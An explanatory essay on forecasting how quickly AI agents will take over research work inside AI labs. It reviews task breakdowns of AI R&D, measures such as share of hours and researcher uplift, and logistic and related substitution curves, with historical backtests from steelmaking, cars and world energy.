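# Forecasting How Fast AI Takes Over Human Work in AI Research

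## What does it mean for AI to take over research work in an AI lab?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do to build new AI systems. It includes work to make the systems safe as well as more capable. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents are programs that take an instruction in plain language and carry out many steps on their own. They now write much of these companies' code, and researchers have begun to hand them whole experiments.

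Forecasters could use the logistic substitution model to estimate how long the handover to AI will take. The model describes how a new technology takes share from an old one along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again when little remains to replace. Analysts have applied such models to other technologies since 1971. To apply one to AI R&D, forecasters must choose the total that AI's share is measured against, and the possible choices, such as tasks, hours or lines of code, give very different answers.

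The date matters because AI R&D produces the next AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. Copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock as long as there were chips to run them. A shortage of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into a company's routines could slow the loop, so Chan and colleagues say only that "at least some speed-up" is plausible. Even that could cause trouble if safety research and public institutions fail to keep up. There is already some evidence of an effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier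 pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the test results. Outsiders can check little of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists as most informative.

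### The research cycle, task by task

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks, since a machine can take over part of a job without taking over the rest. Their standard source in the United States is O\*NET, a government database that covers about 1,000 occupations. The entry closest to an AI researcher is O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which lists 15 tasks, including designing computers and the software that runs them, approving budgets, and taking part in staffing decisions. The first task on the list, analyzing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", could cover nearly everything that happens in an AI lab, from fixing a typo in a script to inventing a new kind of neural network. A forecaster using this list therefore couldn't record that AI had taken over fixing typos but not inventing neural networks.

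In June 2026, three researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, proposed a finer list. They argued that forecasts of automated research had relied on whatever was easiest to measure. Some forecasters extrapolated effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Others extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Neither measure shows which parts of a researcher's job AI now does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides the job into more than sixty tasks, grouped in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

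A small project illustrates each phase. Suppose a team suspects that cleaner training data would make a model better at mathematics. The team first decides whether the idea deserves several days on expensive chips ahead of other ideas. Then someone designs the experiment, choosing how large a model to train, what to compare it with and what result would count as success. In the build phase, engineers write the code that filters the data and trains the model, and they prepare the mathematics test. Next they run the experiment on a cluster of machines and keep it from failing. They analyze the scores to see whether the gain is real or just luck in one run. Finally they communicate the result to colleagues, who must decide whether to use the cleaner data in the company's next large model, and the cycle starts again.

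Epoch AI divides each phase further. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service reliable for users of the finished model. The three researchers split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They divided research taste, which is skill in choosing the questions and experiments worth pursuing, even more finely because people disagree about it. Research taste includes deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe.

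Coding, experiment design and evaluation come up repeatedly in debates about automation, and none of them matches a single phase of this cycle. Coding belongs mostly to the build phase, though engineers also write code to launch runs and plot results. Experiment design covers the design phase and the part of the decide phase where researchers pick what to test. Evaluation, which measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves, spans several phases because it includes building the tests, running them and working out what the scores mean.

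Authors also draw the boundaries between research tasks differently. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and produced an earlier breakdown of the work that puts both writing code and debugging under "designing experiments". Chan and colleagues follow roughly the same scheme. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses only two categories, engineering and research, and counts overseeing model training as engineering. So a claim that AI has taken over half of "experiment design" could mean that it writes the scripts or that it chooses the experiments, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Owen's interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, and none expected this of forming hypotheses or analyzing results.

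Any list of research tasks describes how people do research today. Epoch AI's researchers note that AI systems might not need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can pass results to each other in other ways, and that new tasks may appear. Chan and colleagues expect that human effort could shift toward checking whether AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Such changes make AI's share of research work hard to track over time, because the total work changes along with the part that AI does.

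### How much of a task AI does

After listing the tasks, Epoch AI's researchers rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. They call the ratings quite subjective. Monitoring a training run can illustrate each level of the scale. Training a large model can take weeks, and during that time somebody has to notice when a machine fails or the model stops learning, and fix the problem.

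| Rating | What AI does, on Epoch AI's scale | How an engineer might monitor a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The engineer reads the charts and logs and fixes every fault. |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how the work goes | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means. |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a human drives and reviews everything | AI summarizes the night's logs and marks odd spots. The engineer looks into each one. |
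| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction while a human makes the decisions | An agent traces a sudden jump in errors to a batch of bad data and drafts a fix. The engineer decides whether to stop the run. |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, an agent finds the fault and prepares a restart from the last good copy. The engineer approves it. |
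| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement | The agent handles the run from start to finish. The engineer reads a report afterwards. |

At level 4, the company still needs an engineer who would recognize a bad restart. Whether a level-4 task counts as "done by AI" is a matter of definition, and the choice greatly changes the share of work attributed to AI. Anthropic has since used Epoch AI's levels to build an index of its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, AI led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026 and performed none of the measured work autonomously, but over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher.

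### Five quantities that people confuse

Even after we define a task, "how much of the research does AI do?" has at least five answers, and they can differ widely at the same moment. Consider a hypothetical lab with ten researchers who each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in all. Before AI, they spent half of that time on coding and half on everything else, including choosing questions, planning experiments, reading results, and talking to each other. Then they adopt a coding agent.

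One measure of how much research work AI has taken over is the share of tasks it can do. The lab's list has 50 tasks, and the agent can complete 30 of them to an acceptable standard, so the share is 60%. This figure gives a ten-minute task the same weight as a two-day task. It also includes tasks that the agent can do but researchers may still do themselves.

The share of working time that AI replaces is lower. Code that used to take the lab 200 hours a week now takes 50. The researchers spend 20 hours writing a tenth of the code by hand and 30 instructing the agent and checking what it produces. AI has replaced 150 of the original 400 hours, or 37.5%. Hours are a fairer measure than a count of tasks, but the time a task takes may not reflect its importance. In Owen's interviews, high-level planning took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity, and one participant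 warned that the overall impact of automation could be much greater or smaller than the share of hours suggests.

Another measure is the share of output that AI produces. The agent writes 90% of the lab's code, which is the figure most likely to reach a headline. Because an hour of coding now achieves so much, the researchers still spend 200 hours a week on it and produce four times as much code as before. Much of the extra code may be worth little. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate lots of code of very low value.

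Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a human researcher gets done. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, distinguishes two versions. A serial uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. A parallel uplift of 2 means that it is as useful as having twice as many researchers, which can be worth less when each step of a project has to wait for the one before. To get from code to serial uplift, Kwa borrows a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

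Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the quantity of code, N is the quantity of all other work, and β is the fraction of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and nothing else grows, output grows by M^β. For the invented lab, M is 4 and β is one half, so the uplift is the square root of 4, which is 2. The uplift is smaller than the growth in code because the quantity of other work has not grown.

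The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for scarce thinking. Economists measure how easily one input can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution. If code could not make up for thinking at all, and every experiment needed a fixed amount of each, the lab would do best to spend 80 hours on code and 320 on everything else, and the uplift would be 1.6. Asking researchers directly does not remove the difficulty. People who race through tasks they would otherwise have skipped gain a lot of speed but not much value, so METR (2026) asked users of AI tools about speed and value separately.

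The R&D speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance raises the overall pace of AI progress. It is usually smaller than the uplift, because progress also depends on compute for experiments, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. The invented lab, where AI writes nine tenths of the code, has an uplift of 2, so with compute unchanged its speed-up is 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

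Kwa ran the same calculation for Anthropic, whose contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. With half of researchers' time going to code, that implies an uplift of 2.83 and a speed-up of 1.77. Both would be lower if AI writes wordier code than people do or if much of the new code is barely useful, and some of Kwa's colleagues give these objections more weight than Kwa does. Converting uplift to speed-up is the least certain step, because nobody has measured the exponents well enough to settle how much uplift a lab needs to double its overall pace. Greenblatt's exponents imply about 3.5, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about 5. Anthropic had suggested that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which the Redwood post rejects as far too high.

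Of the five quantities, only the three shares suit a logistic curve in its usual form, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Uplift and speed-up are multiples, and their definitions set no upper limit. A curve fitted to one share also does not forecast another. In the invented lab, a forecaster who tracked lines of code would say that the takeover was nearly over, while one who tracked hours would say that most of it was still to come. In real labs, the companies largely choose which of these numbers outsiders see. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes access to evidence on the automation of AI R&D as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

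## How does a logistic substitution model work?

John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric developed the standard version of the model to forecast how fast a new product or process would displace an old one. Their paper *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971) starts from three assumptions. The first is that many technical advances replace one way of meeting a need with another, as when steelmakers change furnaces but still sell steel. The second is that once the new way accounts for a few percent of the total, it will eventually account for all of it. The third is that its share grows at a percentage rate "proportional to the remaining amount of the old left to be substituted", as quoted in Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977).

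A person and an AI agent can write the same training script, so in an AI lab they compete to meet the same need. Checking an agent's work fits the substitution model less well, because nobody had to do it before there were agents.

The threshold of a few percent is a generalization from past cases. Most attempted innovations fail, as Robinson (1979) notes in *Technological Shift*, so Fisher and Pry needed a way to identify those likely to succeed. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, suggested a possible reason for the threshold's level. A new industry first depends on outside money, an "investment in faith", and its share grows quickly. Then it has to pay its own way, and its share grows at a slower, lasting rate. In their energy data, the change usually came at 2% or 3% of the market, though natural gas kept up its early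 pace to about 10%. A curve fitted only to data from before the slowdown will therefore predict the takeover too early. AI companies sell the agents that their own researchers use, which may give them reasons for early adoption that have little to do with saving labor.

### From the assumptions to a straight line

Let f be the new technology's share of a stated total and t the time. The percentage growth rate of the share is (1/f) × df/dt. Fisher and Pry made it proportional to what remains of the old technology, 1 − f. Multiplying both sides by f gives the equation of the model:

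df/dt = k f(1 − f)

Growth is slow at first because f is small, and slow at the end because 1 − f is small. It is fastest at 50%. To find the curve, divide both sides by f(1 − f). Since 1/[f(1 − f)] equals 1/f + 1/(1 − f), integrating over time gives

ln f − ln(1 − f) = kt + constant

Let t₀ be the date at which the share reaches 50%. The left side is then zero, so the constant must be −kt₀, and

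ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

or, without the logarithm,

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

Solving for f gives the S-shaped curve itself, f = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))).

The ratio f/(1 − f) is the odds. A share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or one unit of the new for every four of the old. The logarithm of the odds, called the logit, rises in a straight line over time with slope k. The model is appealing in practice mostly because a forecaster can plot the logits of past shares, draw a straight line through them and extend it to estimate when the new will reach a given share.

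The takeover time is how long the share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The odds are 1/9 at a share of 10% and 9 at a share of 90%, so they must grow by a factor of 81. Since the odds grow as exp(kt), this takes (ln 81)/k, which equals (2 ln 9)/k, or about 4.39/k. The curve is symmetric, so the share rises from 10% to 50% in the first half of this period and from 50% to 90% in the second half.

Two numbers, k and t₀, therefore determine the whole curve. If k is positive, the share always approaches 100%. The equation cannot forecast a takeover that stops partway, whatever data it is fitted to, because Fisher and Pry assumed that substitution goes to completion.

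### Two changes of furnace

Fisher and Pry fitted the curve to 17 substitutions, and Peterka reprints their results. One of them is the replacement of the open-hearth furnace by the basic oxygen furnace, which blows oxygen into molten iron and makes steel much faster. Its takeover time was 10.5 years, with the midpoint in 1968. The slope is then 4.39/10.5, or about 0.42 per year. From these two numbers we can recover the fitted curve:

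| Year | Odds, new to old | Logit | Share of the new furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.035 | −3.35 | 3.4% |
| 1964 | 0.19 | −1.67 | 15.8% |
| 1968 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1972 | 5.3 | 1.67 | 84.2% |
| 1976 | 28 | 3.35 | 96.6% |

The odds multiply by 5.3 every four years, while the share gains 12 percentage points, then 34, then 34 again, then 12. An analyst in 1964 who knew only the shares for 1960 and 1964 would have forecast 28% for 1968 by adding another 12 points. Assuming constant percentage growth would have given 73% for 1968 and more than 300% for 1972. Extending the straight line on the logit scale gives 50% for 1968 and 84% for 1972.

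The open-hearth furnace had itself replaced the older Bessemer process over 42 years, centered on 1907. The two substitutions in steelmaking therefore differed in speed by a factor of four. When there is too little history to measure k directly, Marchetti and Nakicenovic use the pace of earlier substitutions in the same system, which seems reasonable for energy but would have been badly wrong for steel.

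Real readings scatter around the line. The worst outliers among the 17 cases came from synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort went into speeding up the switch from natural rubber. Measurement error also matters, especially for shares near 0% or 100%, where the logit scale stretches small differences. With the steel slope of 0.42, mistaking a share of 2% for 3% shifts the estimated date by a year, compared with about five weeks for mistaking 50% for 51%.

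Forecasters usually fit the line by least squares, which treats each reading as independent. *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* argues that ordinary least squares is inadequate for both estimating the curve and forecasting from it, because each year's share depends heavily on the previous year's. Ten monthly readings from one AI lab contain less information than ten independent ones would, so the usual error bars are likely to be too narrow.

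### Takeovers that stop short

A company might let agents do everything except approve expensive training runs. AI's share of the work would then level off below 100%. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, describe how the forecaster A. W. Blackman allowed for this in 1973 by adding a ceiling, F:

ln(f/(F − f)) = k(t − t₀)

With a ceiling F, the midpoint t₀ is the date at which the share reaches half of F. If the ceiling is 80%, the curve is steepest at 40% and the share never reaches 90%, so the takeover time must be measured from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. On the ordinary logit scale, the line flattens as the share approaches the ceiling.

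The ceiling has little effect on early data. Kucharavy and De Guio (2009), in *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting*, point out that a logistic curve far below its limit is almost the same as exponential growth. If two technologies both start at 2% with the steel slope, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other 50%, their shares after four years are 9.8% and 9.1%.

A fixed ceiling may also be too simple. *Synthetic Fibres In The Wool Textile Industry* (Powell, Polasek and Burley, 1963) studied how American mills switched from wool to synthetics, and let relative prices change both the speed of adoption and the share that synthetics would eventually hold. The ceiling on AI's share could likewise rise if cheaper agents made it worthwhile to hand over work that people would otherwise keep.

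Other modelers kept the ceiling but changed how the share approaches it. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka report that the Fisher–Pry and Blackman curves tend to forecast too high a share. A. L. Floyd's alternative adds the term F/(F − f) to the left side of Blackman's equation. This term grows very large near the ceiling, so the last stretch takes much longer. With F at 100%, going from 50% to 90% takes 3.3 times as long as going from 10% to 50%. Floyd's curve tends to forecast too low a share, and in 1976 Sharif and Kabir proposed multiplying his term by an adjustable weight to get a curve in between. The weight is one more number to estimate, and the data needed to estimate it come late in the substitution.

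### More than two competitors

The Fisher–Pry equation covers only one old technology and one new one, but energy transitions have usually involved more than two. Coal was still replacing wood when oil arrived, and gas followed oil. Marchetti and Nakicenovic worked on this problem at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) and applied their solution to about 300 cases.

In their version each technology goes through growth, saturation and decline. During growth and decline its logit follows a straight line, up and then down, and the slopes come from past data. Only one technology saturates at a time. It is always the oldest one whose share is still growing, and it gets whatever the others leave:

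saturating share = 1 − the sum of all other shares

As newer rivals expand, this remainder grows more slowly, peaks and begins to shrink. Marchetti and Nakicenovic end the saturation phase when the ratio of its logit's curvature to its slope reaches a minimum, a rule they chose because it matched several past substitutions. After that, the technology's logit declines along a straight line, and the next oldest technology enters the saturation phase.

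A new energy source needed about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, which corresponds to a slope of 0.046 per year. The model does not predict when new sources will appear, so it can include a source only after its introduction. For nuclear power, Marchetti and Nakicenovic had a starting point but no reliable slope, so they assumed a cautious one.

Peterka found a solution that needs no special rule for saturation. In it, the logarithm of the ratio of any two technologies' shares follows a straight line over time. World data for oil and natural gas gave a nearly horizontal line, so neither was gaining on the other.

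An AI lab also has more than two ways of working. As tasks move up Epoch AI's automation scale from "collaborates" to "leads", the share of work at exactly "collaborates" will rise and later fall, so a single logistic curve will fit it badly. The share at "collaborates" or higher avoids this problem because work that moves up a level still counts toward it.

### Why would the slope stay constant?

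A straight line fitted to past data justifies a forecast only if whatever set the slope keeps working in the same way. Researchers have proposed several causes, each of which is a different reason to expect the slope to hold or to change.

The oldest explanation is that an innovation spreads like a contagious disease. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka list its conditions: the population has a fixed size N, every pair of members meets equally often, each meeting between a user and a non-user has the same chance of converting the non-user, and nobody stops using the technology. If A people already use it, the number of meetings that could convert someone is proportional to A(N − A). Dividing by N to get the share of users, f = A/N, gives df/dt = k f(1 − f), where k is the product of the meeting rate, the chance of conversion and N.

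On this account the slope stays constant as long as people stay equally easy to persuade, which they may not. Marchetti and Nakicenovic summarize Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of 12 industrial innovations as concluding that firms imitate faster when an innovation is more profitable and more slowly when it requires more investment. Profitability can change during a substitution. *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution* (Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller, 1981) lets the strength of imitation vary over time, which makes the curve lopsided and moves its steepest point away from 50%. Imitation surely plays some part inside an AI lab, where researchers sit near each other and see what works. But a useful tool can spread through a company of a few thousand people in weeks, so imitation alone would probably produce a short takeover, and something else must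 cause any further delay.

Peterka derived the curve from money instead. Suppose that a technology grows by reinvesting its own earnings. Let P be its yearly output, p the market price, c the cost of producing one unit, and α the capital needed to add one unit of yearly output. Then spending on new capacity equals earnings:

α dP/dt = P(p − c)

Dividing by αP shows that output grows at the percentage rate (p − c)/α. Now write this for the old and the new technology, with the same price and the same α, and subtract one from the other. The price cancels:

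d/dt ln(P_new/P_old) = (c_old − c_new)/α

The ratio of the two outputs is f/(1 − f), so the left side is the rate at which the logit rises. That gives

k = (c_old − c_new)/α

The slope, k, is the cost advantage divided by the investment needed per unit of capacity, which agrees with Mansfield's finding. For example, suppose a ton of some material costs $100 to make in the old way and $90 in the new, and capacity for one ton a year costs $100. Then k is 0.1 per year and the takeover time is 44 years. If the new way cost $80, the takeover time would be 22 years. If it cost $110, k would be negative and the new way would die out however large its early share, as airships did in competition with airplanes. Peterka handles differences in quality by subtracting from a product's cost whatever extra buyers will pay for it.

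The price cancelling out also explains why market shares follow smoother paths than total output. A boom or slump affects both technologies, so subtracting one growth rate from the other removes its effect.

Bernard Spinrad, who worked at the same institute, rejected this starting point in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution* (1979). He argued that growth is self-financed in a centrally planned economy, whereas in a market economy outside investors put capital wherever they expect the best return. Also, in capital-intensive industries the price exceeds running costs for almost every technology, so Peterka's first equation makes even uneconomic ones grow exponentially. Spinrad replaced the equation with a rule about profits that leads to the same mathematical form with different parameters, though he admitted that the rule was "entirely arbitrary". The details of financing therefore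 affect the slope of the logistic curve but not its shape.

Spinrad also asked why investors don't put everything into the cheapest technology at once. In both models, a technology grows in proportion to how much of it already exists. Spinrad interpreted this as caution by investors, since a technology that others have already built is safer to build and its costs are better known. Something similar could slow the handover in an AI lab even where agents are cheaper, because researchers have reason to delegate more of the kinds of work that agents have already done well.

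Peterka's derivation also requires that the old technology's output fall no faster than its equipment wears out, a condition that fits research poorly. A steel company keeps running a furnace that it has already paid for, but a lab can move a researcher from coding to other work in a day. If the need for investment slows AI's takeover of research, that investment is more likely to be in chips and in the tools and permissions that agents need to work inside the lab's systems.

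For k to stay constant, the cost advantage has to stay roughly proportional to investment. In the theoretical volume of the institute's energy study, also titled *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, the group conceded that this assumption was perhaps a weak point. Peterka thought it realistic once a technology was well established, since experience lowers both production costs and the cost of new capacity. Peterka also showed that an average value of k works well if k does not vary too drastically. In *Forecasting technological substitution*, Silvennoinen and Väänänen let costs and prices vary freely and found that a technology's share need not move in only one direction.

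### Falling costs

Costs usually fall as producers gain experience, and producers have more left to learn about a new technology than an old one. *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change* (Robinson, 1980) simulates this effect in two competing industries. More output brings more experience, which lowers costs and raises profits, and the profits pay for more capacity. This feedback loop is much stronger in the new industry than in the old one, until learning slows in the new industry too.

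The outcome depends on how the two learning curves compare. If the new product starts out ten times as expensive as the old one, it loses money, attracts no investment and never gains the experience that would make it cheap, unless it finds a niche where buyers will pay a high price. Plastics found one as a substitute for tortoiseshell and whalebone before they competed with glass and metal. If the new product starts at half the old cost, it immediately makes a profit and attracts investment. The cost each technology eventually reaches also matters. Computers ended up orders of magnitude cheaper than human calculation, whereas picking fruit by machine costs about as much as picking it by hand, and machines have spread slowly in orchards.

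In Peterka's formula, learning steepens the slope by widening the new technology's cost advantage. In the example above, suppose the new cost starts at $95 and falls to $80 while the old cost stays at $100. The cost advantage grows from $5 to $20, and if capacity costs the same throughout, k rises from 0.05 to 0.2 per year. The logit then curves upward, so a forecast based on early data predicts too slow a takeover. Once learning levels off, the line straightens. AI agents have been improving quickly, both through experience in use and through the research they assist, so a constant slope is a less safe assumption for them than it was for furnaces. Some forecasters therefore plot the curve against effective compute instead of time.

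### Differences among users and tasks

An S-shaped curve can also arise without imitation or reinvestment. For example, a harvesting machine pays for itself on a large farm before it does on a small one. As the machine gets cheaper, smaller and smaller farms buy it. If most farms are medium-sized, sales start slowly, surge when the price is low enough for them, and tail off among the smallest farms.

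In AI R&D the tasks take the place of the farms. Imagine a scale on which we can place both the difficulty of each task and the ability of the best agent, and suppose that AI does every task below its ability. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve much like the normal, and ability rises by r points a year, then AI's share follows a logistic curve exactly. Its slope is

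k = r/s

where s measures how widely the difficulties spread. Twice the rate of improvement halves the takeover time. A wider range of difficulty lengthens it.

This explanation seems to suit research work best, since the main obstacle to having agents choose experiments is that they do it badly, not their price or a lack of recommendations from colleagues. But it depends on two strong assumptions, that ability rises at a steady rate and that task difficulties form a single hump. If research consists of a large group of routine tasks and a separate group that requires research taste, AI's share will rise, level off and rise again. A forecaster who saw only the first wave might mistake the pause for a ceiling. Kucharavy and De Guio describe modeling such cases by adding two logistic curves. Applied to the number of American nuclear weapons tests, this method gives one wave of growth that was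 fastest in 1963 and another centered on 1983.

Improvement can also be uneven simply because new capacity arrives in large units. Robinson restricted the earlier simulation to cases where each new production unit is small compared with the market, because a single steel plant that raised a nation's capacity by half would produce a jump instead of a smooth curve. A new AI model reaches all of a company's researchers at about the same time, so it may change their work suddenly, as the steel plant would, rather than gradually, as when farmers buy harvesters one by one.

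### The Bass and Gompertz curves

Two other S-shaped curves often compete with the logistic. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published one in 1969 to forecast first purchases of durable goods such as refrigerators. Bass assumed that some people buy on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers:

df/dt = (p + qf)(1 − f)

Here f is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, p is the rate of independent purchases, and q is the strength of imitation. When p is zero, the model is a logistic curve, and its logit has a constant slope of q. Otherwise the slope of the logit is q + p/f, which falls as f grows. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4 per year, the slope is 0.9 per year when the share is 2% and 0.42 when it is 50%. An order from management to start using agents would work like p, so anyone who fitted a logistic curve to the first months after the order would forecast a takeover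 date that is much too early.

The Gompertz curve, which biologists have often used for the growth of plants and animals, follows

df/dt = kf ln(1/f)

The Gompertz curve is steepest at a share of about 37% and approaches its ceiling more slowly than it rose, taking 57% longer to go from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic preferred the logistic because its parameters are easy to interpret and estimate. That convenience is no reason to expect the second half of a takeover to be as quick as the first. If AI takes over the easier research tasks first and the remaining ones are much harder, the Gompertz curve may better predict when AI will take over the last tenth of the work.

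## How well have logistic substitution forecasts turned out?

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) notes that S-shaped curves often fit historical data excellently but then fail to predict what comes next.

Forecasting a substitution is much harder than fitting a curve to a finished one, because the forecaster doesn't know whether it will finish and can't use the later data to choose the slope and midpoint. A backtest lies between the two. The analyst fits the curve only to early data, extends it, and compares the extension with what followed. Backtests can fail, but the analyst usually picks the case knowing how it ended.

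Fisher and Pry's 17 substitutions are mainly evidence that the curve fits. Their takeover times range from about 8 years, for detergents replacing soap in Japan, to 58 years, for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. So an analyst who knew only that a substitution was under way and borrowed a takeover time from another case on the list could have been wrong by a factor of seven.

### Horses and cars

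A logistic curve closely fits the replacement of horses by cars in the United States, but it was fitted long afterwards. In *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, Nakicenovic (1986) reconstructed the shift from old counts of animals and vehicles. The country had four motor vehicles on record in 1895 and 8,000 in 1900. Cars passed 1% of road vehicles shortly after 1900 and reached 50% in 1917. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million horses and mules outside farms.

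An analyst in 1917 could have forecast the rest of this substitution by drawing a straight line on the logit scale through a share of 1% in 1901 and 50% in 1917. Extended to 1930, the line gives 97.7%, while the counts for that year give 98.7%. That is impressive, though by 1917 the substitution was already half over and few people would have expected the horse to prevail.

The result also depends on what one counts. Nobody recorded how many carriages were on the road, so Nakicenovic counted non-farm horses and mules instead, even though a wagon often needed more than one animal. In 1905 the country had fewer than 80,000 motor vehicles, about 3.3 million draft animals outside farms and 22 million on them. Cars therefore made up at most 2.4% of Nakicenovic's total and 0.3% of the total with farm animals included. Excluding farm animals is sensible, since a car can't pull a plow, but a forecaster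 in 1905 would have had to know which of the horse's jobs the car would take to make that choice.

Nakicenovic checked the result against production figures. In yearly output, cars overtook buggies and carriages in 1914 and had replaced virtually all of them by 1924. That was about six years earlier than on the road, because old vehicles stayed in use. There is a similar gap between AI's share of the new code a lab writes and its share of all the code the lab runs.

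In Nakicenovic's account, the growth in the number of cars slowed in the late 1920s because there were no more horses to replace, though many analysts at the time thought the car market was saturated. From then on, the number of cars grew about 4.2% a year, the same rate as the total number of road vehicles since 1850. A substitution curve describes how a total divides between old and new, so forecasting how many cars people will buy also requires a forecast of the total.

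Substitutions within the same industry ran at very different speeds. Four-wheel brakes went from little more than 1% of new American cars in 1923 to 90% in 1927. Surfaced roads took about 75 years to go from 10% of road mileage to 90%. Manufacturers could change the brakes on next year's model without changing anything else, whereas surfacing the roads meant rebuilding a national network. The adoption of AI agents could resemble either case, depending on how much engineers must rebuild a lab's systems before agents can use them.

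### The world energy forecasts

The best-known forecasts made in advance with the model were of the world's energy supply, and they failed badly. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had good reasons to be confident, because the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas had followed smooth paths for about a century and had returned to their old trends after wars and depressions. They wrote that it was "as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock". A few years later, in *The Automobile in a System Context*, Marchetti (1983) fitted logistic curves to the number of cars in nine countries and saw in them a "quasi-biological, internally generated determinism".

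They had also run a backtest, refitting the curves to world data from 1900 to 1920 alone and extending them to 1970. Natural gas had only about 2% of the market in 1920, so its slope was hard to estimate. Even so, the gas forecast was off by only about 7 percentage points after 50 years that included a depression and a world war. The forecasts for the other fuels had smaller errors.

They drew three main predictions from the full data, which ended in the mid-1970s. Coal would fade fairly quickly. Natural gas would become the leading fuel for the next 50 years. Solar power, geothermal power and fusion would play a negligible part over the same period, because new sources take so long to spread. They thought the 1973 oil price shock probably would not upset these predictions, because earlier price changes of similar size had not affected the rates of substitution.

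Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's predictions with the outcome at the end of the century:

| Share of world primary energy around 2000 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

At the pace of earlier energy transitions, an energy source's share takes about 26 years to rise from 25% to 52%. Gas's share in 2000 was therefore roughly what the forecast had given for the mid-1970s. Devezas and colleagues found that the shares of most fuels had barely changed since the mid-1980s.

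The forecast failed on coal, oil and gas, whose slopes Marchetti and Nakicenovic had measured from long records. Their figure for nuclear power was about right, though they had more or less guessed it and called nuclear the weakest point of their predictions. They assumed a cautious slope, which gave nuclear 6% of the world's energy in 2000. The three fossil fuels actually supplied about 87% that year and dams about 6%, which leaves at most 7% for nuclear power and everything else.

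Their national forecasts were bolder. Working from only 15 years of data, they predicted that coal would disappear from the Netherlands in 1980 and oil in 1990. They also expected oil to be virtually gone from West Germany and Britain by 2000. These results follow from the rule that the saturating source, here oil, gets only the market share that the others leave. Gas had spread very fast in these countries, partly because it could use pipes already laid for gas made from coal, and extending its early growth left almost nothing for oil. Marchetti and Nakicenovic saw the difficulty and asked what cars would run on in 1995. They suggested methanol. They conceded that they might have overestimated gas, but thought that a slower rise would delay the end of oil by only a few years.

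The forecast for American electricity depended heavily on guessing when nuclear power's fast early growth would slow. Nuclear power passed 1% of generation in 1967 and was still growing steeply when the data ended. Extending that trend unchanged put its share above 60% in 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected a slowdown, as with other young technologies, and their adjusted curve gave about 30%. Smil's *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* (2008) puts the actual share at 20%, with coal still producing half of the country's electricity.

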